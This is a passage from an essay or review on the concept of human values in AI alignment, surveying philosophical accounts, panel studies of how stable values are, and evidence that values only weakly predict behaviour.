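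Most AI systems in wide use do not make such distinctions. According to a research brief by an institute at the Technical University of Munich, IEAI (2026), their designers assume that a system that acts in line with people's preferences will also act in line with their values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this is a mistake, because a ranking of options does not show the reasons behind it. They take values to be evaluative concepts such as honesty, beauty or health, which both describe a thing and assess it, and they hold that people construct their preferences from these concepts.

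The standard way of modelling human choice in machine learning shows what the ranking leaves out. It gives the probability that a person picks an option c as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility, or how much of what they want the person can expect to get from it, and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at high β the person almost always picks the best option. Because the surveyor leaves out the cracks nine times for every time he reports them, β multiplied by the difference in expected utility must equal the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If β is positive, leaving out the cracks must therefore have the higher expected utility. His occasional honest report can be treated as an error in this model, but nothing in the model represents his shame.

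A defender of the model can correctly say that the utilities cover everything that follows from a choice, and that the employee prefers lying and keeping his job to being honest and losing it. This ranking may be enough to predict his next report under the same threat. But a system with only this ranking would have little basis for predicting what he would do if his employer retired.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options using each of several concepts, weighs the results as far as possible, and then decides. The surveyor evaluates a draft for its honesty and for its effects on his job and his colleagues. The threat changes how he weighs these, but not his idea of an honest report. The weighing may also fail to produce a ranking, as in the hard choices that Chang describes, and a single utility scale cannot represent that failure.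 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democracy in which she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security without political freedom.

### Values as what people attend to

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values more narrowly, as criteria people attend to when choosing and care about for more than practical reasons. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, whether it is intimate enough for a real conversation may be a value, while whether it is open is only a practical criterion. This definition divides "honesty" into several values. Among people who care about honesty, one attends to how strong the evidence for a statement is, another to how a listener might misunderstand it, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are.

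To test the definition, they recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a chatbot might get: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do homework, or a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participants about what ChatGPT should consider in answering. If someone offered a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the result on a card, which participants could edit, and 97% of participants arrived at a card.

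To connect the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write short stories in which a person moved from one participant's value to another's, and asked participants whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the team recorded a link between the two values for that kind of situation. The process usually took about 15 minutes and produced a network of 85 values and 100 links, which the team calls a moral graph. It contained only one small cycle, in which the judgements of greater wisdom led back to the starting value. Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

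These numbers are encouraging, but the method produces some of the agreement. The definition excludes slogans, where people on opposite sides of the abortion debate differ most visibly, and the network leaves out conflicts that nobody could resolve (about 4% of cases). GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Participants endorsed other people's values about equally often whether those values had been expressed for a different question (38.3% of the times they saw them) or for their own (38.2%). This suggests the values apply widely, but the software had picked out cards that resembled the participant's own. The study also relied on what people said they would attend to and did not observe their choices.

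The definition leads to yet another answer about the surveyor, which depends on whether he still attends to the truth of his reports. He still has the value if he notices every crack and winces as he leaves it out. If a year of false reports has taught him not to look, he has lost it, even if he would pass a questionnaire about honesty as easily as before.

### Wanting, judging and caring

Philosophers' accounts of what it is to value something also diverge. Lewis took valuing to be desiring to desire, building on an idea that Harry Frankfurt had used to explain free will. Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires, and may want a particular desire to move them to act. The surveyor wants to keep his job, but he also wants his concern for the truth to win when the two conflict. On this account he still values honesty, and he resembles an addict who takes the drug while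 wishing not to want it.

Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person better than any other desire. He proposed that to value something is to judge it good, and that people's judgements can differ from what motivates them. This account fits the surveyor if he coolly judges that he ought to report the cracks but has no wish to be the sort of person who does. Watson later conceded that people can wholeheartedly pursue something they don't judge best.

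Samuel Scheffler thinks valuing something takes more than desiring it or judging it valuable. Someone who values a thing believes that it is valuable, treats it as a source of reasons, is emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, and feels that these emotions are appropriate. This explains how people can think many things valuable but value only a few. The woman with the adopted child believes that every child matters, but only her own child's fever keeps her awake. If the surveyor's shame wore off while his opinions stayed the same, then on Scheffler's account he would have stopped valuing honesty, but on Watson's he would not.

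Each of these accounts works best on a different kind of case, so they need not be rival theories of the same thing. Frankfurt's suits addiction, where people want to be rid of a craving. Watson's suits someone deliberating about what to do, and Scheffler's suits love and grief. An assistant that helps a smoker to quit needs to know which cravings he wants to be rid of, and can largely ignore how emotionally attached he is to his health.

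### The case for keeping several concepts

The best precedent for pluralism is the concept of species in biology. Biologists have defined species as groups whose members can interbreed, as groups that occupy the same ecological niche, and as branches of the tree of descent. The first definition is useful for studying how populations of birds become separate species, but not for classifying bacteria that reproduce without mating. The other definitions also have uses and limits. Biologists and philosophers argued for decades about which was correct, and the dominant view now is that several are important and none is privileged.

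Pluralists about values can argue the same way. To predict what the surveyor will write tomorrow, we need to know what moves him. To give him advice he can accept, we need to know what he believes matters. An inspector who checks his work needs to know what standards he applies, and a legislator deciding whether to ban such reports needs to know what is at stake for house buyers. Someone with only one of these concepts would have to reinvent the others under new names.

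This argument does not make every use of the word "values" acceptable. A definition that counted a surveyor's hay fever among his values because it affected his handwriting would be no more useful than the word "cause". The argument also doesn't rule out that one concept explains the others, as the genetic code explains many facts about inheritance that people once studied separately. To show that no concept is the real one, pluralists have to respond to each candidate as it is proposed.

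### Disputes that survive a ban on the word

Pluralism would matter little if all disputes about values were disputes about words. In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers offers a test for this, in which the people who disagree try to state their disagreement without the key word. If they can't find anything left to disagree about, the dispute was verbal. Two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet will probably find that they agree about its size and orbit, but if they are arguing about whether Oswald killed Kennedy, they will still disagree about who fired the shots.

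Suppose two of the surveyor's friends disagree about whether his values have changed, and they agree to stop using the word "values". One says that fear determines what he writes, and the other says that he still condemns false reports. Each accepts the other's claim, so they disagreed only about what the word means. Many arguments about whether an addict or a politician has "really" changed may be of this kind.

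At least part of the disagreement about the woman's values remains after the word is banned. People who believe in a stable core and people who believe in change can still ask whether careful reflection at twenty-five would have led her to the same conclusions about children as careful reflection at forty-five. That question doesn't contain the word, and its answer doesn't depend on a definition. Turchin's opponents can likewise ask whether looking inside a person's brain would reveal which of their choices were mistakes.

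Pluralism also leaves open the hardest question, which is whether the assistant should write the report that the surveyor's fear would produce or the one that his conscience would. Chalmers thinks that some concepts are bedrock, meaning that nobody can restate a dispute about them in simpler terms, and "should" is a plausible example. People who agree on every fact about the surveyor, and on how to use every other word, may still disagree about what the assistant should do for him.

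### Whether one concept is basic

A psychologist may reply that the causal concept is the basic one, because only causes produce behaviour. If the surveyor's professed belief in honesty never affected what he did, an engineer who wanted to predict or control anything could ignore it. But the belief makes him reprimand trainees and lie awake at night, and might one day make him resign. The psychologist also has to say which causes are values. Tiredness and the wording of a question influence choices too, but few people would call them values. To exclude them, the psychologist has to appeal to what people endorse or think desirable, and so needs one of the other concepts.

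Vanessa Kosoy, whose case Turchin and Denkenberger summarise, argues that "values" is a single natural concept, because it is part of the concept of intelligence and because we can easily imagine aliens who worry about giving their own values to machines. Kosoy conjectures that a simple mathematical theory of imperfect rationality would define a person's values well enough for practical purposes. The definition would be slightly vague, like that of the sun's centre of mass, which depends on exactly which particles belong to the sun. Kosoy also argues that denying the concept altogether would be nihilism, because it would leave no reason to do anything.

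Pluralists don't deny the concept in this way, because they accept several concepts that can each supply reasons. The comparison with the sun also understates the problem. Changing which particles count as part of the sun barely moves its centre of mass, whereas a report that is honest under one concept of values can be dishonest under another. But Kosoy's conjecture is a fair challenge. If somebody found a theory that derived people's standards, beliefs and motives from one underlying quantity, and predicted when they would diverge, there would be a good case that "values" had meant that quantity all along.

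Other critics would start with the desirable things themselves. When people believe that honesty is desirable, their belief is about honesty, so the worth of honesty seems to come before anyone's opinion of it. That order may be right in ethics, but it is wrong for an assistant that has to find out what its user cares about, since people can devote their lives to worthless things. What people care about and what is good also have to be kept separate because writers on AI often confuse them. The AI researcher Nina Rimsky observes that people who say AI should follow human values don't usually mean to include Hitler's. They are using a description of what people care about to make a claim about what is good.

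The same slide occurs in experimental work. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, defines a value as a belief that something is desirable or should be the case, and argues that such beliefs enter into apparently technical findings. When researchers report that training made a model more helpful, they have usually relied on people's ratings. But people may underrate how much a long and careful answer helps them, because it takes effort to read. Anyone who thinks so could conclude that the training worked less well than reported. Dung finds that researchers rarely identify such assumptions as ethical in the studies he discusses.

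### Whether pluralism allows people to cheat

If a word has several acceptable meanings, people can change the meaning halfway through an argument. This could happen in the argument from stable values to control. Its second premise, that values last, is easiest to defend if "values" means beliefs about what is desirable, because long-running surveys cover those beliefs. Its third, that values explain choices, is trivially true if "values" means the causal factors behind choices. Its fifth, that values are good enough to act on, sounds plausible if "values" means things that are worth having. Each premise may then be true under a different meaning of "values", in which case the conclusion would not follow.

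Pluralists can answer that their view gives a way to catch the error. Someone who thinks "values" has only one meaning is more likely to miss a switch between meanings, and most of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed did not define the word. A pluralist has to say which concept each premise uses and keep to it. This makes the argument for control harder to defend, because evidence that people's beliefs about honesty last for decades does not show that those beliefs will govern what they do under threat.

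A more practical worry is that engineers cannot design a machine around "values" if the word has four meanings. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that value learning requires, at the very least, a definition of "human values". Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, agree that designers have to take a position. They criticise systems that learn from preferences, because someone who puts a career before relationships makes the same choices whether out of ambition or under pressure from others. They also criticise systems that follow written principles with no further structure. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful to users" could support giving the answers, refusing, or only explaining the ideas.

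Their solution is to restrict what counts as a value without deciding which values are right, as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without determining what people say. One restriction is that a value must be part of living well and not merely a means to something else. Others require a value to come from a real practice, to hold up from different points of view, or to correct a mistake in a value the person held before. Edelman and colleagues say this work is still mostly theoretical.

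A pluralist can accept all of this, because building a machine is a purpose like any other, and designers may choose the concept that serves it best. A definition that suits a general assistant might be wrong for a fraud detector, because detecting fraud depends on what people will do, not on what they cherish. A drawback of pluralism is that somebody has to choose a concept when the surveyor's assistant must produce one report, and that choice partly determines how the assistant will treat the surveyor and the people who buy the houses.

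### Whether to stop saying "human values"

The blog post *Don't use the phrase "human values"* recommends dropping it. The phrase can mean what one person prefers, what most people prefer, what they would prefer after reflection, or what is morally good. Writers who use it therefore often assume, without saying so, that everyone would agree after enough thought, or that what people want must be good. The post advises them to say whose preferences they mean, and to write "moral goodness" if they mean that.

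A reply, *The ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug*, defends the vagueness on two grounds. The first is that a precise term would distract people. Newcomers to AI alignment want to argue about whether machines should pursue love or follow the Bible, when nobody yet knows how to make a machine reliably pursue anything. They are like the committee in an old joke that is planning a nuclear power plant but spends most of its time on the colour of the bicycle shed, because everybody has an opinion about that. A vague phrase lets newcomers fill in whatever they like and get on with the technical problem.

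This is a reasonable way to begin a conversation, but "alignment target" is just as usefully vague and doesn't suggest that the target is good or that everyone shares it. The reply uses that term where it fits. Treating the choice of target as a detail is also risky, because how the machinery has to work depends on whether people share the target and whether it will stay the same. An assistant built to serve whatever its user fears most would need different sensors, data and safeguards from one built to serve the user's conscience.

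The other reason is stronger. The reply uses "a human's values" as a placeholder for something that is not quite preferences, goals, morals or feelings, and that its author cannot yet describe properly. A commenter on the original post similarly argued that people don't understand how wants work well enough to separate them cleanly. Someone may say she wants to go to a shop when she only wants the food she believes it sells, and she may want that food only because her body lacks some nutrient. Another commenter noted that "preferences" and "moral goodness" are about as ambiguous as the phrase they would replace.

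Pluralists can accept a placeholder if its users remember that it may stand for more than one thing. People once used "heat" for both temperature and the amount of heat a thing contains. In the eighteenth century the chemist Joseph Black showed that these differ, since melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting warmer. Nobody had to decide which was the real heat, but building a good steam engine required distinguishing the two.

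## Whether people's values last: evidence from surveys over years

People call several things values, but researchers have tracked only one of them at length in the same individuals: beliefs about what is important in life. Panel studies, in which the same people answer the same questionnaire again after months or years, can therefore test only whether these beliefs last. The surveyor who left cracks out of his reports would probably rate honesty as highly after that year as before it, so his honesty would appear stable in a panel study. A questionnaire about what people value now also can't show what they would value after full information and careful thought.

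### Keeping one's place and keeping one's score

Rank-order stability is how far people keep their place relative to one another on a value. Researchers express it as a correlation, where 1 means people's earlier scores predict their later ones perfectly and 0 means they don't predict them at all. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the group's average score. Suppose four friends rate the importance of security from 1 to 7 at age 25 and again at 45. The table shows two possible results.

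| | At 25 | At 45, if everyone rises | At 45, if the scores reshuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Jon | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Kemal | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Lucy | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with scores at 25 | | 1 | 0 |

If all four friends' security scores rise by two points, the correlation between their old and new scores is perfect, although they all care much more about security than before. If the scores are instead reshuffled among the friends, the average stays the same, but Ines's score at twenty-five doesn't help predict her score at forty-five. An assistant that kept the old answers would be wrong about all four friends in both cases. It could correct for the rise by adding two points to every score, but after a reshuffle it would have to ask each of them again.

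Neither measure shows whether a person still ranks her values in the same order, which matters more for an assistant that serves only her. Researchers can measure this by correlating her rankings of several values from two different years.

### The long panel studies

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, tracked the values of 1,599 Dutch people who answered seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The correlation between a person's ranking of nine values at the start and at the end averaged .61. It averaged .64 for baby boomers and .48 for millennials, who were in their teens and twenties at the start. For a quarter of the participants, it was below .47. Even the higher figures are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because most people rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so two strangers' rankings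 would also be somewhat alike.

Rank-order stability averaged .53 between one survey and the next, one to three years later, and .44 over the whole twelve years. Most of the movement between surveys must have been temporary, perhaps the result of a passing mood or a misread question. If it had all been lasting, with each interval's changes added to those before, the correlation over six intervals would have been roughly .53 to the sixth power, or about .02. Dividing .44 by .53 gives .83, a rough estimate of how well people's underlying priorities kept their order. The estimate assumes that every survey is equally noisy and that little lasting change happens between one survey and the next.

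Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed eleven years of the same panel, with 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. They cite research in which values correlated at only .75 over six weeks, too short a time for much real change. In their own data, about half of the variation in scores came from differences among the same person's answers, but differences in people's steady trends accounted for only 1 to 2% of the variation. On average, universalism, concern for all people and nature, rose by about a fiftieth of a standard deviation a year (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread). Stimulation and achievement fell at a slightly slower rate, and self-direction, benevolence and conformity had no clear overall trend.

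Values can look steadier than they are when people drop out of a long-running study. Leijen and colleagues kept only people who had answered every survey, 24% of those who took the first. They were almost four years older on average than the original sample, and older people tend to change less. Smallenbroek and Stanciu included people who had missed surveys and reached mostly similar results, which is reassuring, although a single answer can't show whether someone's values changed.

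The longest records come from Germany. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, from an average age of 28 to 46. They also used 19,566 questionnaires completed over 26 years by 7,833 members of the general population born in about the same years. Only 22% of this second group had answers spanning the whole period. All four of Schwartz's broad groups of values changed until about age forty, and changed most between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties. The activists' average for conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition, rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8. Their openness to change dipped in their thirties and then recovered, but in the general population it fell and levelled off.

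People's rank relative to others also became more stable with age. In the general population, scores for conservation correlated at .46 over two years in the early twenties and at .72 over four years in the forties. This survey measured conservation with two questions, about the importance of a happy partnership and of having children. The rise in the average may therefore show that people came to care more about family in the years when many start one, not that they became more attached to tradition. Something similar happened in her thirties to the woman who emigrated and then adopted a child.

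A broad score can also stay the same when changes within it cancel out. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a survey of 80,814 people by the psychologist Andrés Gvirtz and colleagues. Within conformity, older people put more weight than younger people on respect but less on behaving properly. Within benevolence, they cared more about being attuned to others' needs and less about actively helping. Answers to twenty specific questions explained about 12% of the variation in people's ages, while scores for the four broad groups of values explained about 4%. Each person answered only once, so these may be differences between generations rather than changes with age. But if individuals do change in these ways as they age, panel studies that average such questions together will miss some of the change.

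### Whether important values last longer

It matters little if an assistant is wrong about values its user hardly cares about. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested whether important values are more stable than unimportant ones. They asked 2,875 Australians, whose average age was 54, to pick the most and least important value in each of 21 sets of five, once in 2017 and again in 2019. Most participants also answered a questionnaire about personality traits, such as sociability and anxiety, which describe how people tend to act and feel.

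Over the two years, the 20 values had an average correlation of .55, compared with .75 for 15 traits. Ordinary correlations give one figure for everybody. Lake and colleagues also used quantile correlations, which use everyone's answers but estimate the strength of the link at a chosen point in the distribution, such as among people who care a lot about a value. At the 80th percentile of importance, the average was .77 for values and .74 for traits. Power over resources, a value that covers wealth and material control, had an ordinary correlation of .57, but its quantile correlation rose from .25 at the 20th percentile to .92 at the 80th. The traits showed no such upward trend.

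Measurement error could produce this pattern if people answered carefully only about their favourite values and guessed at the rest. Lake and colleagues reply that stability would then drop sharply just below the top and stay low, whereas for most values it declined steadily. They also expect this type of questionnaire to be least accurate about values of moderate importance, which would make stability dip for those values. These are good replies, but other teams need to repeat the result with other questionnaires. The sample had also shrunk from 7,453 people, and those who stayed were older and cared more about security and following rules, and less about excitement, pleasure and power, than those who left.

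The result is weaker support for a stable core than it appears, because the percentiles compare people with one another. Someone at the 80th percentile for power over resources cares about it more than most people do, but may still put it well below her family. The finding is therefore that people hold on to a value more firmly when they care about it more than most people do. This pattern also had exceptions among benevolence and security, the values this sample ranked highest overall. For the caring form of benevolence, the correlation was .50 at both the 20th and the 80th percentile. An assistant could be fairly confident that someone unusually keen on money will still be keen on it in two years, but less confident that someone unusually devoted to the people close to her will still be unusually devoted to them.

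### Lasting updates and passing moods

When someone gives a new answer, an assistant needs to know whether to treat it as a lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test that needs three surveys of the same people. If people make lasting updates, their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does, because it includes the latest update. If they have settled dispositions and only waver around them, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. In symbols, the expected third answer is

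E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's first, second and third answers, α is a constant, β is how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the second answer's share of the weight. Settled dispositions imply φ = 0.5, and lasting changes of mind move it towards 1.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions that the General Social Survey had put to the same Americans three times at two-year intervals. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% showed no evidence of lasting updates. One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first survey and the second. If all of them had merely wavered, about 129 would have given their new answer again in the third survey. In fact 147 did, an excess of 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample.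 This excess undercounts the people who really changed, because the 129 assumes that all 257 wavered. Correcting for that doubles the estimate to about 37 people, still under 2%.

Answers about gay rights, however, showed signs of lasting change at a time when the subject was prominent in politics. So did habits that other people or physical objects help to maintain, such as going to church or owning a gun. For some questions, including whether most people can be trusted, lasting updates appeared only in people aged thirty or under. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the questions separately for each of three panels, giving 536 sets of data. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and lasting updates in 16%. People count as settled even if their answers vary almost at random, as long as the average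 stays the same.

Four years may be too short to detect slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), by the sociologist Philipp Lersch, used surveys that followed the same people for up to 36 years, and its model allowed each person's answers to drift steadily in one direction. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that this model fitted best for 297 of Lersch's 428 questions, but that people's answers moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years on average. In their own analysis of 609 questions from five countries, they also found that change was common but usually small compared with the differences between people. In the United States, they found less change among college graduates than among others.

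These results favour a machine that waits for repeated evidence before concluding that someone has changed. But the average change could be 0.07 standard deviations even if 95 people in a hundred stayed the same and the other five changed by a large amount, 1.4 standard deviations. The woman would be one of the five, and an assistant that relied on the average would be wrong about her for years. The results are also indirect evidence about values, because most of the questions were about policies, habits and opinions. Someone can change her mind about abortion law while caring as much as before about freedom or the protection of life.

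### Life events, migration and the pandemic

Large changes in values are more likely when people's lives change, as the woman's did when she emigrated and when she adopted. The psychologist Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues found that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation. They also followed Finns from the Ingria region who moved from Russia to Finland. After the move, security and universalism became more important to the migrants, and power and achievement less so. Two years after the move, many of these shifts had partly or wholly reversed. An assistant that learned the woman's values just after she emigrated might therefore have mistaken a temporary adjustment for a lasting change.

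It is hard to tell whether an event changed someone's values or their values led to the event, because people choose many of the events in their lives. Smallenbroek and colleagues mention a study of English police trainees that found signs of such self-selection. Likewise, the woman may have adopted because her interest in family life had already begun to grow.

People don't choose to live through a pandemic, so it gives a somewhat cleaner test. Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, surveyed 187 Italians in July 2020, when infections were low, and again about 100 days later, at the peak of the second wave. Correlations between the two surveys ranged from .71 to .78 for the four broad groups of values, and the average changes were negligible, at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. But individuals differed in how they changed, and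 the 44 people whose finances had worsened since the pandemic began were more likely than the others to attach greater importance to conservation. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and nobody had measured the participants' values before the pandemic, so the largest changes may already have happened by July.

Vecchione also describes two studies that began before the pandemic. In Australia, conservation became more important after the outbreak, then declined slightly by the end of 2020, while openness to change fell and then recovered. Concern for the welfare of others kept falling. In Poland, security became more important two weeks into the first lockdown, but most of that increase had disappeared two weeks later. Some other changes lasted throughout the study, including a rise in concern for nature and tolerance. The pandemic produced both lasting and temporary changes, and researchers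 could not have distinguished them in the first month.

### Whether people foresee their own changes

At twenty-five, the woman gave her assistant an instruction that didn't allow for her changing her mind. *The End of History Illusion* (2013), by the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, suggests that many people would make the same mistake. The three surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some described how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. People in their thirties remembered changing more since their twenties than people in their twenties expected to change by their thirties. The same gap appeared at older ages. In another experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see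 their favourite band from ten years ago play now.

Critics object that the main comparison is between some people's memories of change and other people's forecasts. The gap could arise because people exaggerate how much they have changed, rather than underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach and colleagues answered this for personality, but not for values, by citing a panel study in which people had changed about as much as others remembered changing. A proper test of the illusion would record people's forecasts and survey the same people again ten years later.

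Predicting little change can also be reasonable. A young man may be sure that he will change in ten years without knowing whether he will care more or less about security. If a questionnaire asks him to predict each score, his best guess may be his current score, and researchers will then record that he expects no change. To find out what he expects, they would need to ask how uncertain he is. An AI assistant could ask a user the same thing before accepting an instruction meant to last for decades.

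### Change across generations and countries

A country's values can change even if no individual's values do, because the old die and the young replace them. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that values change mainly in this way. In his theory, people's basic priorities form while they are growing up and then mostly stay the same. Those who grow up in hardship put economic and physical security first, while those who grow up in prosperity care more about freedom and self-expression. As countries grow richer, each generation's priorities therefore differ from those of the one before.

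Kiley and Vaisey's results broadly fit this account, since most of the opinions they tested seemed settled by adulthood. They mention that in 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and that three decades later support was so low that the General Social Survey dropped the question. On gay rights, however, some adults changed their minds and did not change back.

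The Dutch evidence is harder to interpret. Leijen and colleagues attributed most of the differences between older and younger people to their generations, but Smallenbroek and Stanciu attributed most of them to age, using the same panel. Neither team can fully exclude the other's explanation, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the year of birth. Someone who was sixty in 2010 was born in 1950, and someone who was thirty was born in 1980, so a difference in their values could come from age or generation. An eleven-year panel is too short to follow anyone from thirty to sixty. Both teams found that younger generations care more about pleasure. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found few other differences between generations, which counts against Inglehart's theory, at least in one rich country.

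Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether prosperity shapes values in the same way everywhere, which might lead richer countries to similar values. They used survey data from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022, and found that national values had moved further apart. The split was sharpest on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries pulled away from the rest. Countries with similar incomes did tend to have similar values throughout the period, but being neighbours became an increasingly good predictor of similarity.

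*Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), a summary of the study, compares Canada and Hong Kong, where wealth per person grew by similar amounts between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Teaching children to work hard became less important to people in Canada but more important to people in Hong Kong. Inglehart himself came to believe that a country's religious and historical traditions have lasting effects, which would help to explain such cases. The surveys covered only some values, and countries may have moved closer together on others. On tolerance, however, a company would have found it easier in 1981 than in 2022 to aim one AI system at values common to all 76 countries.

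## Whether values settle what people do: evidence on behaviour

A person can hold a value for forty years and seldom act on it. If a surveyor believes in honesty but falsifies nine reports in ten, an assistant that predicted his reports from that belief would be wrong about those nine. The argument that stable values can guide the control of AI requires values to explain people's choices as well as to last. Psychologists usually measure the link between values and behaviour by asking people what matters to them and correlating the answers with what they do.

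### What a correlation of .3 is worth

*Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) surveys earlier work and reports that significant correlations between people's general moral values and particular things they do reach at most about .2 to .3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, so values account for at most about 4 to 9% of the differences in how people behave.

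Suppose the people of a town spend an average of 10 hours a month helping others, with a standard deviation of 5 hours, and helping correlates at .3 with how much they value benevolence. The best prediction for someone whose benevolence score is one standard deviation above average is 10 + .3 × 5, or 11.5 hours. Guessing 10 hours for everybody would typically be off by 5 hours. Using the benevolence scores reduces the typical error to 5 × √(1 − .3²), or about 4.8 hours, an improvement of roughly a quarter of an hour.

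If both scores follow a bell curve, a person in the top half of the town for benevolence has about a 60% chance of being in the top half for helping. Those odds would help a charity choose which thousand people to write to, but an assistant that used them to decide something for one person would be wrong about two times in five.

### Volunteering, lockdown rules and meat

Van den Berg and colleagues ran three studies in the Netherlands, using shortened versions of two questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how relevant considerations such as cruelty or unfair treatment are when they judge right and wrong. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire asks how much people agree with statements such as "You should always return a favor if you can."

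The first study compared 2,320 people's concern for care and fairness with whether they volunteered for certain kinds of organisation, such as religious or environmental ones, and how many hours of informal care they gave. It found no detectable link with either. The second asked 1,396 people how well they had followed the rules of the first coronavirus lockdown. People who cared more about fairness kept their distance slightly more strictly. But four moral values together explained at most 2.7% of the variation in any type of compliance beyond what age, gender and education explained.

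The third study tested whether narrower values predict behaviour better. Among 2,379 people, general concern for care and fairness did not predict how often they ate chicken and barely predicted how often they ate meat substitutes. Answers to questions about animals, such as whether society has a duty to promote their welfare, predicted how often people ate substitutes about three times as strongly. Adding these answers raised the explained share of the variation in eating substitutes from 5.2% to 9.9%. They hardly improved the predictions for chicken, but chicken was a poor test because someone who gives up beef for moral reasons may eat more chicken.

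Some of this weakness comes from the tests rather than the values. People can give informal care only if somebody they know needs it, and 74% gave none. In the lockdown study, answers to questions about the same value were not very consistent, which lowers correlations, but this can't explain much of the weakness. The largest correlation in that study, between fairness and keeping one's distance, was .15, and the usual correction for unreliable questions would raise it only to about .19.

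### Where a value can fail to reach action

In a model that van den Berg and colleagues adapt from the psychologist James Rest, four things have to happen before a value affects what someone does. One is that the person notices the value is at stake. A passer-by who hears a girl scream may not know whether friends are teasing her or bullies are harassing her. People also overlook the harm in habits they have never questioned, or tell themselves that the victim deserved it. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* that a value and an action go together only if the person believes the action is an instance of the value. Two people may care equally about nature, yet only one recycles because the other thinks recycling does no good.

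The person then has to judge what the value requires and whether it outweighs others. In one of van den Berg and colleagues' examples, a civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty refuses to rush a friend's permit through, but would not toss a coin to decide whether to save that friend or a stranger from drowning. One value can also support opposite actions. Care for others might lead one driver to speed a sick mother to hospital and another to keep to the limit for fear of hitting someone. Questionnaires reveal little of this, because people can rate every value as very important without saying what they take each one to mean.

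After judging what is right, the person has to form an intention to do it, despite self-interest and the expectations of bosses and friends. The surveyor fails at this step because he fears for his job. Finally, the person has to carry out the intention. Someone who has resolved to visit a lonely neighbour may be too tired after work, or the neighbour may not be home.

If people got through each of the four stages 80% of the time, they would act on a value only 41% of the time (.8 × .8 × .8 × .8). Real decisions are less orderly than this, and people sometimes act first and then persuade themselves that they did nothing wrong.

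Behaviour can also change values. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* (Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of Israeli adolescents in which a fall in aggression was followed by a rise in concern for others. One explanation is that people work out what they value partly by observing what they do. A surveyor who has filed false reports for ten years, for example, might decide that honesty had never mattered much to him. If this explanation is right, some of the weak correlation between values and behaviour reflects the effect of behaviour on values.

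### Seminary students in a hurry

Situationists hold that circumstances explain more of what people do than their character or values do. They often cite *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973), in which students at Princeton Theological Seminary each prepared a short talk and then walked to the building next door to record it. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a wounded stranger after a priest has walked past, and others about careers for seminary students. An assistant told some students they were late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, every student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

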